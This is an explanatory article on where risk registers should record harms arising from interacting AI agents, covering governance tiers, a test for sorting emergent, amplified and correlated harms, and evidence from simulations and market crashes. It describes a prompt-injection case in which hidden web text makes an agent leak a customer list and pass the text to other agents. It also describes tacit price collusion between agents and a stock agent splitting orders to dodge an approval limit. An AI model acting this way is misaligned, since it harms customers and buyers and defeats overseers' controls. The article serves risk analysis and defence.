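# Recording risks that arise when many AI agents interact: whose register should hold them

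## Risk registers, AI agents and who answers for them

A risk register is a maintained list of the risks an organisation faces. For each risk, it gives a description, an estimate of how likely and how serious the harm is, the measures against it, its current status and the name of someone who answers for it. Companies, public agencies and engineering projects keep risk registers, and many now include the risks of artificial intelligence.

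Most AI entries in risk registers concern one system and one organisation. If a chatbot might give a customer wrong advice, for example, the firm that runs it records that risk. This arrangement works less well for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without a person approving each step, because agents from different organisations increasingly act on one another. Some harms come only from that contact: agents with a shared goal fail to work together, one agent's error spreads down a chain, many agents fail at once, or prices rise although nobody agreed to raise them. These are interaction risks, meaning risks of harm that arise or grow because AI agents act on one another or act alike, and that testing each agent alone does not reveal. Anyone who wants to record such a risk must first settle whose register it belongs in.

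### What a register contains

In its December 2025 guidance on cybersecurity and enterprise risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the international standards body's definition of a risk register as a "record of information about identified risks". It uses the US budget office's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Those objectives belong to the organisation that keeps the register.

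NIST's own example of a risk has nothing to do with AI. A building crew cuts a fibre-optic cable that nobody had protected, and a company loses the use of its financial systems. Written out as an entry, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Loss of the financial systems after a break in the cable to the data centre |
| Cause | Construction work severs a cable that runs without protective conduit |
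| Consequence | The data centre loses its connection and staff cannot reach the financial systems |
| Likelihood | Low |
| Severity | Major |
| Controls | Lay the cable in conduit; give building crews a map of its route |
| Owner | Head of network operations |
| Status | Open; conduit work under way |

The scenario is NIST's and the other details are illustrative, since another company would rate the risk differently and give it to someone else.

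Organisations usually combine likelihood and severity into one rating, which managers use to decide which risks to deal with first. Many read the rating off a grid. The UK Core hazard log, which covers health software, has a grid meant for risks to patients. It fits cables only loosely, but the rating is worked out in the same way. A low likelihood and a major consequence give 3 on a scale where 5 is unacceptable. If the conduit reduces the likelihood to very low, the rating falls to 2.

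A register entry is only a summary. Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management*, NIST's companion volume, recommend backing each entry with a fuller "risk detail record" that covers the history of the risk, the analysis and the people accountable. They add that a similar template would work for any type of risk. Large organisations also merge their registers, from single systems to divisions to the whole enterprise, where senior officers and the board see the most important risks together. NIST's scheme has no level above the enterprise. NIST warns about emergent risks in complex systems and about dependence on outside suppliers, but always from the viewpoint of a single enterprise.

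Safety engineers keep a hazard log, which is similar to a risk register but stricter. *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022), a UK Ministry of Defence procedure for military projects, describes the log as a running record of a system's hazards, the accidents they could cause and the events that lead from one to the other. It covers conceivable accidents as well as those that have happened. Nobody may delete a hazard from the log. If a hazard turns out not to matter, the log's administrator closes the entry, marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and records why. The ministry's shorter guide, *Hazard Log*, suggests a status field to show whether an entry is new, is awaiting confirmation of the safety measures, or describes a risk that is now as low as reasonably practicable. An entry stays open until someone confirms the safety measures.

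NIST's template gives each risk one accountable owner and names the people responsible for particular actions in the detail record. The Ministry of Defence instead gives each control an owner. A hazard usually needs several controls of different kinds, so no single person owns it except whoever has authority over the whole project. The main contractor might own a design change, the training authority a lesson for maintenance crews, and the user a new operating procedure.

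That second approach suits AI agents better, because the organisation best placed to keep an entry may have no power to carry out the remedy. Here, the holder is the organisation that has the entry in its register and must keep it current. A control owner is a party able to carry out a given measure against the risk. In the cable example both are in the same company, so the difference hardly matters.

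### Agents and the parties around them

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes an AI agent as software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, to plan and carry out its own actions towards a goal that a person has set. The department's page summarises a longer study of the same title by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), which it commissioned from the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and published on 10 August 2026. The study defines an agent by a loop in which the software plans a step, acts, reads the result and plans again. For example, a pricing agent might read competitors' prices, work out a change, post it, look at the next day's sales and adjust. The model does the planning, while the software around it turns the plan into an action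 and brings back the outcome.

Chess engines and rule-based automation also run such loops, but Reid and colleagues leave them out and focus on agents that use a language model, because these can take on almost any task. By the same reasoning, older pricing software counts as a narrower system, though it can also react to a rival's price.

Two agents form a multi-agent system as soon as one can affect what the other does or knows, even if they never exchange messages. A file that both can edit or a price that both can read is enough.

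Four kinds of party stand around an agent:

- The model developer trains the AI model and supplies it to others. EU law calls this company the provider.
- The deployer puts an agent to work for its own purposes. A shop that lets an agent set its prices is a deployer, whether it built the agent or bought it.
- The platform operator runs the marketplace, exchange or shared service where agents meet.
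- The regulator has legal powers over an industry or a kind of conduct, as a financial supervisor or a competition authority does.

One company can fill more than one of these roles. The roles are also harder to tell apart when a supplier runs the agent on a customer's behalf. Reid and colleagues count this as one agent that the supplier and customer deploy jointly, so the arrangement alone does not create a multi-agent system.

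UK health care already gives the makers and users of software separate safety duties. The UK Core hazard log explains that one clinical safety standard applies to organisations that build software and another to the care organisations that deploy it, and that both have the force of law under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. A hospital therefore has its own risks to manage even when the manufacturer has managed its share. Both duties, however, concern a product that one party makes and another uses.

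### Three tiers of governance

How far any of these parties can reach depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers, based on the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents in contact.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation runs every agent in the system. In an office help desk, for example, one agent might sort staff requests while another resets passwords, and the employer can inspect, change or switch off both. One agent can still misread what another passes to it, but the employer holds every control and would normally hold the register entry too.

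Under **federated governance**, several organisations send agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from whoever runs the environment. Sellers that use pricing agents on an online marketplace are an example. Large retailers, according to Reid and colleagues, already run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Each seller controls its own agent, while the marketplace controls the terms of participation and the technical systems that all the agents use, so some measures against a risk fall to the sellers and others to the marketplace. For example, a seller can cap its own prices, but only the marketplace can require every seller to take part in a joint test.

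In **open environments** no central body sets the rules. A traveller might ask a personal assistant agent to check in for a flight and pursue a lost-luggage claim with the airline, and the assistant then deals with whatever it finds on the web. OpenClaw, an open-source agent-building framework released in January 2026, made such errands possible for ordinary users. The organisation the assistant contacts may not know who sent it, or even that it is software. Reid and colleagues advise organisations at this tier to assume that any unknown agent could be hostile. The only common rules are standards that participants adopt voluntarily, and the registries and reputation systems to support them are still immature.

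Each tier has the risks of the one before it and adds its own. Messages are misread between companies and on the open web, as they are at the help desk. When the agents belong to different companies, their makers may never have tested them together.

Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters the federated or open tier by choosing to operate there. This is hard to reconcile with their caution that an organisation may file a system under singular governance because it built the system to deal with people, such as customers or suppliers. Suppose an electricity company has two agents of its own, one that answers billing questions and another that changes account details. Then a customer hands a refund dispute to an agent, or to a web browser with an agent built in. An outside agent that the company neither chose nor controls is now part of the system, and failures that belong to the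 wider tiers become possible. The company has changed nothing on its own side, and although it chose to open a service to the public, it never chose to open one to the public's software.

The company's tier depends on the customer. If the customer has logged in and can be relied on to follow the terms of use, the exchange falls under federated governance, but an exchange with an anonymous customer falls in the open tier. Reid and colleagues report that agents are starting to use customer-facing services. Under a Mastercard scheme that went live in Australia in January 2026, merchants can recognise when an agent has made a purchase, but a firm that answers typed queries on its website may get no such signal.

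The Ministry of Defence tells its projects to update the hazard log when a change in the operating environment brings a new hazard. The arrival of an unannounced agent is such a change, but whoever keeps the log can record it only if somebody notices.

### Ten sellers, one marketplace

The department's summary starts from the premise that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. An invented example shows how this affects record-keeping. Ten sellers offer the same kettle on one online marketplace, and each uses an agent to set its price. Every agent passes its seller's tests before launch. Each agent stays within its price limits, obeys the marketplace's rules, sends nothing to the other sellers and earns a reasonable margin. Over the following months, the price rises from $40 to $50 at all ten sellers, while the cost of making and shipping the kettle does not change.

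The Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses an example with two agents to show how prices could rise this way. One agent raises its price by a dollar, and the other independently does the same. From the price record, rivals appear to match increases and not undercut them, so the agent plans another increase. The pattern is more fragile with ten sellers, because one persistent undercutter could break it, and evidence is needed on how often real markets behave this way. No test of a single agent would reveal the problem, and each seller's logs would show an agent that followed the market. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap, meaning that a deployer can monitor its own agents fully and still not see the larger pattern they belong to.

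A seller also has little reason to record the risk. If risk is the effect of uncertainty on the organisation's own objectives, a higher kettle price is an opportunity for the seller, and NIST asks enterprises to identify opportunities as well as threats. A careful seller might record the chance of a competition investigation as a legal compliance risk. The extra ten dollars are paid by the buyers, who do not keep risk registers.

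Other parties have other pieces of the evidence. The marketplace has all ten price histories but not the reasoning behind them, and if it takes a percentage of each sale, it also gains from the price increase. The model developer may supply six of the ten sellers without knowing that they compete. A competition authority can investigate but is unlikely to be monitoring kettle prices. Reid and colleagues assign one remedy, monitoring the whole population of agents, to the shared framework, which on a marketplace means the operator. This identifies who owns that control, but not whose register should hold the risk.

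Under the hazard log's rule, anyone who finds a hazard that belongs to somebody else passes the information to the person with authority over that area and notes this in their own log. That is sensible for military projects, where such a person exists. For the kettles, each party could reasonably reply that the entry belongs with one of the others, which leaves open whose register should hold it.

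## Deciding whether a risk comes from the interaction

Deciding who should hold an entry is difficult only when the harm comes from interaction between agents. Many faults in AI agents don't depend on interaction. An agent that invents a refund policy will mislead customers whether or not it ever meets another agent. If the firm that runs it records that fault as an interaction risk, the entry may go to someone who can do nothing about it. The opposite mistake, treating an interaction risk as a fault in individual agents, is just as easy to make. In the kettle example, each of the ten sellers could test its own agent, find nothing wrong and close its entry.

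### The sorting test

A risk counts as an interaction risk if the harm would not occur, or would be rarer or smaller, with each agent running alone or against fixed counterparts. Otherwise, the risk belongs in the ordinary entry for the agent concerned.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, similarly leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report, recommends comparing a group of agents with single agents that do separable parts of the work, though the purpose of that comparison is to find out whether coordination helps. The fixed counterparts, and the sorting into three kinds below, extend these ideas and are not published guidance.

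Some agents have nothing to do alone, so the tester has to give them fixed counterparts. A pricing agent needs rival prices to read, so the tester supplies nine prices that stay at $40 whatever the agent does. If the agent tries $41, it will probably lose sales and come back down, because the climb to $50 requires rivals that respond to its price.

The stand-ins should date from before the trouble began. If the tester instead replays the marketplace's real price history, the agent follows the recorded rise to $50, and the harm seems to occur without any interaction, even though the interaction produced those recorded prices.

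The words "as often and on the same scale" matter because language-model agents can act differently under identical conditions. Reid and colleagues advise repeating a simulation many times and warn that short tests can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. They also consider that changing the wording of a prompt amounts to testing a different agent. When the agents belong to different firms, often nobody can run the comparison, and the answer is a reasoned judgement. The entry should state whether its answer rests on a comparison or on judgement.

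Sometimes a group of agents does better than a single agent. When several agents vote on an answer, they can correct one agent's mistake, and the interaction is then a control rather than a risk.

### Emergent, amplified and correlated harms

A harm that passes the test can be one of three kinds. It is emergent if no agent makes a mistake and the harm appears only in the group, as with the kettles. It is amplified if one agent makes a mistake and others enlarge or spread it. It is correlated if many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or a signal.

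Two changes, made in a simulation or on paper, distinguish amplified, correlated and emergent harms. If correcting one agent's error removes the harm, it was amplified. If the agents still fail together after the links between them are cut but whatever they share is left in place, the harm is correlated. If there is no error to correct and cutting the links ends the harm, it is emergent.

This classification partly follows Reid and colleagues (2025), who separate existing failures that interaction makes more or less likely from failures that interaction creates. They also treat a shared blind spot as a property of the system's specification rather than something the agents do to one another.

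The three kinds need different entries because the cause, the controls and the arithmetic all differ.

An **emergent** harm has no faulty agent to put in the cause field, so the entry has to describe the feedback loop. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, offers a useful way to do this. It uses an existing classification of emergent behaviour in which the parts shape the whole and the whole in turn affects the parts. A system with both reinforcing and restraining feedback can settle, while one with only reinforcing feedback can escalate out of control, as in a nuclear chain reaction. In the kettle example, the reinforcing feedback is the price record that every agent reads, and the restraint is a seller who undercuts or buyers who go elsewhere. The entry should name both, because a control might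 work by weakening the reinforcement or protecting the restraint.

An **amplified** harm starts with an error and spreads as other agents act on it. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. Two possible controls are improving how the forecasting agent reads charts and making the purchasing agent query a tenfold jump. If different firms ran these agents, each control would belong to a different firm. The chart-reading error should also keep its own ordinary entry, linked to the entry for the amplified harm, because it can cause harm without the other agents.

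The entry for a **correlated** harm needs to name the shared component and count the agents that depend on it. The likelihood of such a harm is easy to underestimate. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, all adapted from one base model, that miss the same new scheme. Suppose each agent misses one fraud in ten. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss the same fraud once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). If they share every blind spot, all five miss it once in ten. A register that assumes independence would understate the risk ten-thousandfold. Testing the agents one at a time would not correct the estimate, since each agent would get the same score in both cases. Correlated harms also need different controls, such as a mix of models or updates that do not reach every agent on the same day.

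One event can involve more than one kind of risk. Trading agents might all sell on the same signal, which is a correlated risk, and then sell again in response to the falling price, which is an emergent risk. A single entry can cover both if it lists controls for each.

### What the published lists contain

Hammond and colleagues derive three failure modes from the agents' goals and from whether people want the agents to cooperate.

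In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. Two cars can block an ambulance if one was taught to pull right for it and the other to pull left, even though both are trying to let it through. The goal must be strictly the same, as it is for teammates who win or lose together but not for rivals who want the same prize.

In conflict, the agents' goals differ but overlap, and they reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. This can happen without hostility, as when personal assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later, and other diners find nothing free.

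Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The usual example is sellers' agents keeping prices up, but an AI system that lets through the errors of another system it is supposed to check would also count. Neither case requires intent to collude.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems communicate better, whereas conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals and may get worse with more capable agents. Upgrading to a more capable model could therefore lower the rating of a miscoordination entry and raise the rating of a conflict or collusion entry.

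They add seven risk factors, the conditions through which such failures come about:

- **Information asymmetries:** one agent has facts that another lacks. A buyer's agent cannot trust what a seller's agent reports about a used car, so a fair sale falls through.
- **Network effects:** the pattern of links changes what the whole group does. A news story loses accuracy as one AI system after another rewrites it.
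- **Selection pressures:** training and customers' choices favour some behaviour over others. Agents that earn rewards for beating rivals may become more aggressive.
- **Destabilising dynamics:** agents adjust to one another in a loop. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook.
- **Commitment and trust:** agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, while promises that nobody can revoke are dangerous, as with an automatic system for nuclear retaliation.
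- **Emergent agency:** a group acquires abilities or goals that no member has. Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals might together design a dangerous compound.
- **Multi-agent security:** attackers exploit the links between agents. One hijacked agent forwards the attacker's instructions to the next.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency speculative and say they know of no case among advanced agents that poses an obvious risk.

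Reid and colleagues (2025) list six failure modes for agents that a single organisation controls. The misread chart is an example of cascading reliability failure, and the shared blind spot in the fraud checks is an example of monoculture collapse. In a communication failure, agents misunderstand one another, as when a grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and a public-relations agent announces that power is back to normal. Conformity bias leads agents to a false consensus, as when a panel goes along with one member's enthusiasm for social-media advertising. Deficient theory of mind means an agent poorly understands what the others know or will do. For example, one agent orders a large stock of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, and demand collapses. Mixed motive dynamics arise when agents with separate targets work against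 the organisation that runs them. These examples are all invented, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that reports of real failures are scarce.

Darius and colleagues are concerned with harms to a large part of society. Their scenario for an electricity grid includes herding by trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic markets and communication that emerges among the agents. A scenario for social welfare adds implicit social scoring. More generally, they warn that the quality of AI systems may deteriorate if agents supply one another's training data, and that agents may form echo chambers that work against each other. Such scenarios help show what could happen but are weak evidence of how likely it is.

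*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 sets of safety tests for agents and provides a fourth list. Its category for multi-agent risks includes hazards that are absent when agents operate alone. The table compares that category with the other three lists.

| What happens | Hammond and colleagues | Reid and colleagues (2025) | Darius and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Comparison |
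|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with one goal fail to act together | Miscoordination | Communication failure; deficient theory of mind | No close match | Coordination failure | Overlap |
| Agents with different goals reach a poor result | Conflict | Mixed motive dynamics | No close match | Coordination failure | Similar idea, different words |
| Agents cooperate where people do not want it | Collusion | Part of mixed motive dynamics | Tacit collusion | Collusion | One word, different meanings |
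| One agent's error spreads | Network effects (factor) | Cascading reliability failure; conformity bias | Quality deterioration | Cascading failure | Agree on the event, not on its type |
| Many agents fail alike | Network effects (factor) | Monoculture collapse | Herding, in part | No close match | Overlap |
| Agents' reactions form a loop | Destabilising dynamics (factor) | Dynamical instability (a "risk driver") | Herding; chaotic markets | Emergent harmful behaviour | Overlap |
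| The group gains a new ability or goal | Emergent agency (factor) | No close match | Emergent communication, in part | Emergent harmful behaviour | "Emergent" varies in scope |

Some of these differences in terms could mislead anyone who searches or merges registers. Li and colleagues use "collusion" for agents that coordinate to get round safety limits, while Hammond and colleagues include any unwanted cooperation, such as cooperation to keep prices high. Reid and colleagues (2025) use "miscoordination" even for agents with competing targets, which Hammond and colleagues would call conflict. Darius and colleagues use "emergent" for any behaviour of a whole system that its parts do not explain, which is broader than the sorting test's sense. An entry should therefore describe the event in plain words before it gives a label.

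### Why a risk factor should not have its own entry

The word "mechanism" is also ambiguous. Hammond and colleagues use it for risk factors, which lead to failure modes. Reid and colleagues (2025) use it for the failure mode itself, the way a system fails, which becomes a risk only with a probability and a severity attached. People filling in a box marked "mechanism" could therefore enter either a risk factor or a failure mode.

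In a register, it helps to distinguish risk factors, which are conditions that make one or more failures more likely, from the failures themselves, which are events that can harm somebody. Information asymmetry, for example, is a risk factor that harms nobody until it leads to a failure, such as a sale falling through or two agents acting on incompatible assumptions.

Suppose a risk team at the kettle marketplace works down the list from Hammond and colleagues. It opens an entry for collusion because prices have risen together, one for selection pressures because sellers keep whichever agent earns the best margin, one for destabilising dynamics because the agents react to each other, and one for network effects because six sellers use the same model. All four entries have the same consequence, which is that buyers pay $50 for a $40 kettle. If each entry has its own rating and owner, the harm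 will appear four times in the board's summary. When the marketplace introduces joint monitoring, somebody has to update all four entries, and sooner or later one will be missed.

The remedy is to record the price rise in one entry and list the conditions as its causes. However, a shared model might also contribute to missed fraud and failed bookings, and a team that wants to reduce its dependence on that model needs to see all three risks together. Giving the three entries a common tag lets the team do this without creating a fourth risk.

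A register should still include some of what Hammond and colleagues class as risk factors. They mark five of their thirteen case studies, including the 2010 stock-market "flash crash", with risk factors and no failure mode, because those harms do not depend on how the agents' goals relate. A register limited to miscoordination, conflict and collusion would have no natural place for such events. Error propagation and correlated failure, which Hammond and colleagues place under network effects, can harm people directly, so they should have entries as cascading failure and correlated failure.

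### Four borderline cases

A firm runs an orchestrator, an agent that splits a job among sub-agents. It asks one to search for documents, one to summarise them and one to write code, but forgets a legal check that the job requires. If the sub-agents were replaced with stand-ins that did their parts perfectly, the check would still be missing. A single agent doing the whole job could have forgotten it just as easily. This harm fails the test, even though four agents took part, and belongs in the firm's ordinary entry for the orchestrator. If instead the summarising agent misread a figure and the coding agent built on it, the harm would be amplified and would pass the test. The firm could still hold the entry itself, because it controls every agent.

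Ten companies' help desks use the same model and give customers the same wrong tax deadline. A customer who files late loses the same amount whether or not the other nine companies made the mistake, so the ten harms add up without making one another worse. The case therefore fails the test, although it looks like a correlated failure, and each company records its own harm. It would pass if the failures did extra damage by coinciding, for example if a customer checked the date with a second company, heard the same answer and stopped looking.

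Suppose a web page contains hidden text instructing any visiting agent to send out its owner's customer list, and an agent reads the page and obeys. The theft needs no second agent, so it fails the test and is an ordinary security risk. If the agent also copies the text into messages to suppliers' agents, and they pass it on, the spread passes the test as an amplified harm. Li and colleagues classify attacks from one agent on another as prompt injection, their category for hidden instructions of this kind, rather than as multi-agent risks. A security team that sorted its records the same way could easily fail to tell the suppliers about the spread.

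The hardest case is an example of mixed motives from Reid and colleagues (2025). A retailer's stock agent tries to keep every product available, while its cash agent tries to keep money out of unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, the cash agent delays the orders, and the stock agent marks them all "critical". The cash agent then requires the finance chief's approval for any order above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its purchases into orders of $9,999.

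If the cash agent were held fixed, with the $10,000 limit as a permanent rule that a person wrote, the stock agent might well split its orders anyway. The evasion is therefore a fault in one agent and doesn't come from the interaction. The swings between shortage and surplus do come from the interaction, because they need each agent to keep responding to the other. They are also emergent, since both agents meet their own targets throughout. The retailer needs two entries because the remedies differ. A check that adds up purchases from the same supplier would catch the split orders, but only a change to the agents' targets would stop the swings.

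## Evidence on miscoordination, cascades and correlated failure

The sorting test requires comparing agents that react to one another with agents that do not. Researchers have made such comparisons for some interaction risks, mostly in simulations, and financial markets provide a few real events. An entry can be based on either kind of evidence. Whoever writes it needs to know what kind of agents the evidence concerns, and whether a published figure is the overall frequency of a failure or only its frequency once the conditions for it exist.

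### Agents that fail to coordinate

The example of two cars blocking an ambulance comes from an experiment on models that are now several generations old. Hammond and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one on the US convention for making way and the other on a convention they attribute to India. A model that can read images described each road scene in words, and each copy then chose what its car should do. These copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

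Each specialised driver followed the rule it had learned, so a test that paired it only with drivers from its own country would probably have missed the problem. But the experimenters deliberately paired drivers with incompatible conventions. The 77.5% failure rate applies only when such drivers meet, and an entry would also need to estimate how often that happens. If one encounter in twenty paired such drivers, clashes would block the ambulance in about 4% of encounters. The drivers also could not exchange messages. Agents that can communicate should clash less often, though Hammond and colleagues make an exception for cases where agents must decide in a split second or where messages cost too much.

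In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a wider range of risks, 15 in all. Within each simulation, they kept the agents' roles, prompts and goals the same and changed only some feature of the interaction, such as who could message whom, whether one agent carried a mark of authority, or how the incentives worked. They used an indicator defined in advance to judge whether a run had failed, and they repeated every condition. This is close to the sorting test, although they usually compared one arrangement of agents with another, not with a single agent.

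Several of these simulations produced miscoordination. Agents duplicated work when their instructions left the division of labour unclear. Agents with incompatible requirements could stay deadlocked if the moderator only summarised their positions and had no power to decide. Agents with fixed roles tended to carry on with their own part without asking for clarification when circumstances changed.

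Agents did worst with moderately vague instructions, because their improvisation conflicted with their assigned roles. They followed clear instructions and worked out the job themselves when instructions were very vague, and both led to better results. A team that responds to a miscoordination entry by adding a little detail to the prompts could therefore raise the risk before lowering it.

Huang and colleagues also looked at agents with separate goals. In one simulation, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and two of them could end up moving each other's jobs forward while the other agents' jobs waited. Warning agents to be fair often failed to change such behaviour if nothing in the environment enforced the warning. This affects whom a register should name as control owner, because a deployer can write a warning into its own agent's prompt, but only the queue's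 operator can change the queue's rules.

### Errors that pass from agent to agent

To study cascading failure, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article eight times, each time in a new style, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, it tried to answer the questions from the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to below 60% by the eighth rewrite.

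If the loss were spread evenly across the rewrites, each one would have removed about 6% of the remaining correct answers. An editor who compared each version only with the previous one might well accept that loss. Comparing the eighth version with the original would make the total loss obvious, but in a chain that crosses several firms, the last firm may never see the original.

Part of the loss may come from facts that a rewrite for teenagers left out. The published result does not separate these omissions from false statements, which usually matter more. GPT-3.5 was also old when the experiment appeared, and a current model may lose less at each step. The method is probably more useful to a register than the result. Any firm in a chain could write ten questions about the material that goes in, try to answer them from what comes out, and record its own figure in the register entry.

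Errors also spread through discussion. Huang and colleagues had agents deliberate in repeated rounds where each could read the others' posts. The majority's view tended to win even when the moderator had initially opposed it, and it overrode a minority that had expert knowledge. In other runs, one agent was marked as an authority, and downstream agents dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted the plan it favoured.

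A reviewer at the end of the chain is a natural control for cascading failure. These results suggest, though they do not test this directly, that the reviewer should form a judgement before reading the discussion, because a reviewer that reads it first is open to the same influence as the other agents.

### Mistakes that many models share

The five fraud-detection agents would all miss the same fraud more often if their blind spots overlapped more. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) summarises measurements of such overlap among real models, and it looks large. Errors correlate across language models, and the stock-price predictions of eight models moved together. Ten forecasting models in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In one simulated market, the more capable models acted more alike, which suggests that upgrading the agents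 could increase the overlap.

A figure such as 1.4 is an effective number of independent agents. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a formula for it:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between two agents, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. By this formula, ten agents count as about 1.4 independent agents when ρ is about 0.68. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so adding more agents eventually adds almost no independence.

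Kohli applies the formula to agents that manage people's investments, and builds the correlation from three quantities:

- Concentration among providers is 0.66. This is the sum of the squared market shares of AI chatbots in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of use.
- Agreement between different providers' models is 0.48, a figure that Kohli takes from other researchers' work on simulated trading.
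- The share of each agent's view that comes from its client's personal circumstances is 0.4.

This gives ρ = (1 − 0.4) × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or about 0.49, so millions of agents count as roughly two independent investors. If the market were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, they would count as 3.5.

The 0.4 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 0.8, the same formula gives about six independent investors. An entry on correlated failure can still use this method instead of assuming independence, provided somebody has measured the correlation for the kind of mistake the entry describes, since two models that agree about share prices may disagree about tax deadlines.

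### Automated selling in real markets

The best-known real event is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices, already down that day, fell a further 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Wang and Saxena write that the fall briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars.

In a joint report that September, staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described how a fund manager used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already nervous market. The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading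 volume, so the program sold faster, although few lasting buyers had appeared. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

The program would have sold at a steady pace if its counterparts' trading volume had not responded to it, so the crash passes the sorting test. The crash is largely an amplified harm, since a price limit in that one program might have prevented much of it, but it also resembles an emergent harm because of the feedback loop between volume and selling.

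Kohli describes two older cases of correlated selling. In October 1987, investors managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares with portfolio insurance, which used formulas that call for selling as prices fall. In August 2007, computer-driven funds with similar holdings sold at the same time. These cases are good evidence that automated traders can harm a real market by reacting to one another or by following the same rule. However, they involved fixed formulas and fast trading programs, and a language-model agent may interpret the same situation differently.

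### A run on an investment fund

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), tested two kinds of AI agent in a standard model of a run. A fund has 50 investors with one share each. Twenty of them never act, and the other 30 choose whether to redeem their share now for a payment of 1 or stay until the fund's investments mature. Selling assets in a hurry is expensive, so the fund has to sell 1.25 of assets for each redemption. An investor who stays receives

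2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

where W is the number who redeem and θ, which runs from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment, measures the strength of the economy.

Whatever the others do, an investor does better to redeem if θ is below 0.5 and to stay if it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems but only 0.79 if all 29 other active investors do.

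One set of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning, and had half a million practice rounds. The other set was 30 separate runs of the language model DeepSeek R1, with identical instructions and no practice. Both sets made the right choice at the extremes. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched at a θ of about 0.56, while the language-model investors split. In their written reasoning, some of the language-model investors predicted that the rest would stay, while others assumed even odds or prepared for the worst case.

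Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default, so that an investor who stayed received either the full return or nothing. This did not change the average payoff or the behaviour of the language-model investors, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed far too often, even above 0.77. Each default lowered a Q-learning investor's estimate of the value of staying, so it stayed less often and had fewer chances to correct the estimate. The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same economists, contrasts this result, in which programs coordinate and lose, with pricing experiments in which programs coordinate on high prices and profit.

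The working paper also includes something close to the sorting test. With only one active investor and no default risk, both kinds of agent switched near 0.5, as they should, so the split among the language-model investors comes from the interaction. The effect of default risk is less clear, because the single-investor run left it out. A program might become wary of staying after a few defaults even with no other active investor in the fund. The group certainly adds scale. If all 30 active investors leave, the fund has 12.5 of assets left for the 20 who remain, or about 63 cents for each dollar they had before any return.

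More information helped the language-model investors. When each received a slightly different, imprecise reading of θ, their reasoning converged on a common rule, to redeem if the reading fell below a certain level, and their choices matched the theory. An operator might therefore reduce this risk by changing what agents can see. The experiment used one language model and a single decision with no history, so it is better evidence for a register entry on how such a run could start than for an estimate of how often one will.

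An entry based on this work would count as conflict in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because every investor was trying to maximise its own return.

### Trading agents that sell together

Wang and Saxena tested more recent language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, giving each one shareholding to manage. All three sold the whole holding after a single fake headline. They did the same when shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of the US company Emulex by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents followed the decisions measured in the tests.

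With 400 agents, the fake headline crashed the market in every run, because every agent sold everything in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. This is a correlated harm, because the agents were all reacting to the same headline. In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of the 2010 one from 9.2% to 17.3%. That is closer to an emergent harm, because each agent's sales gave the others more reason to sell.

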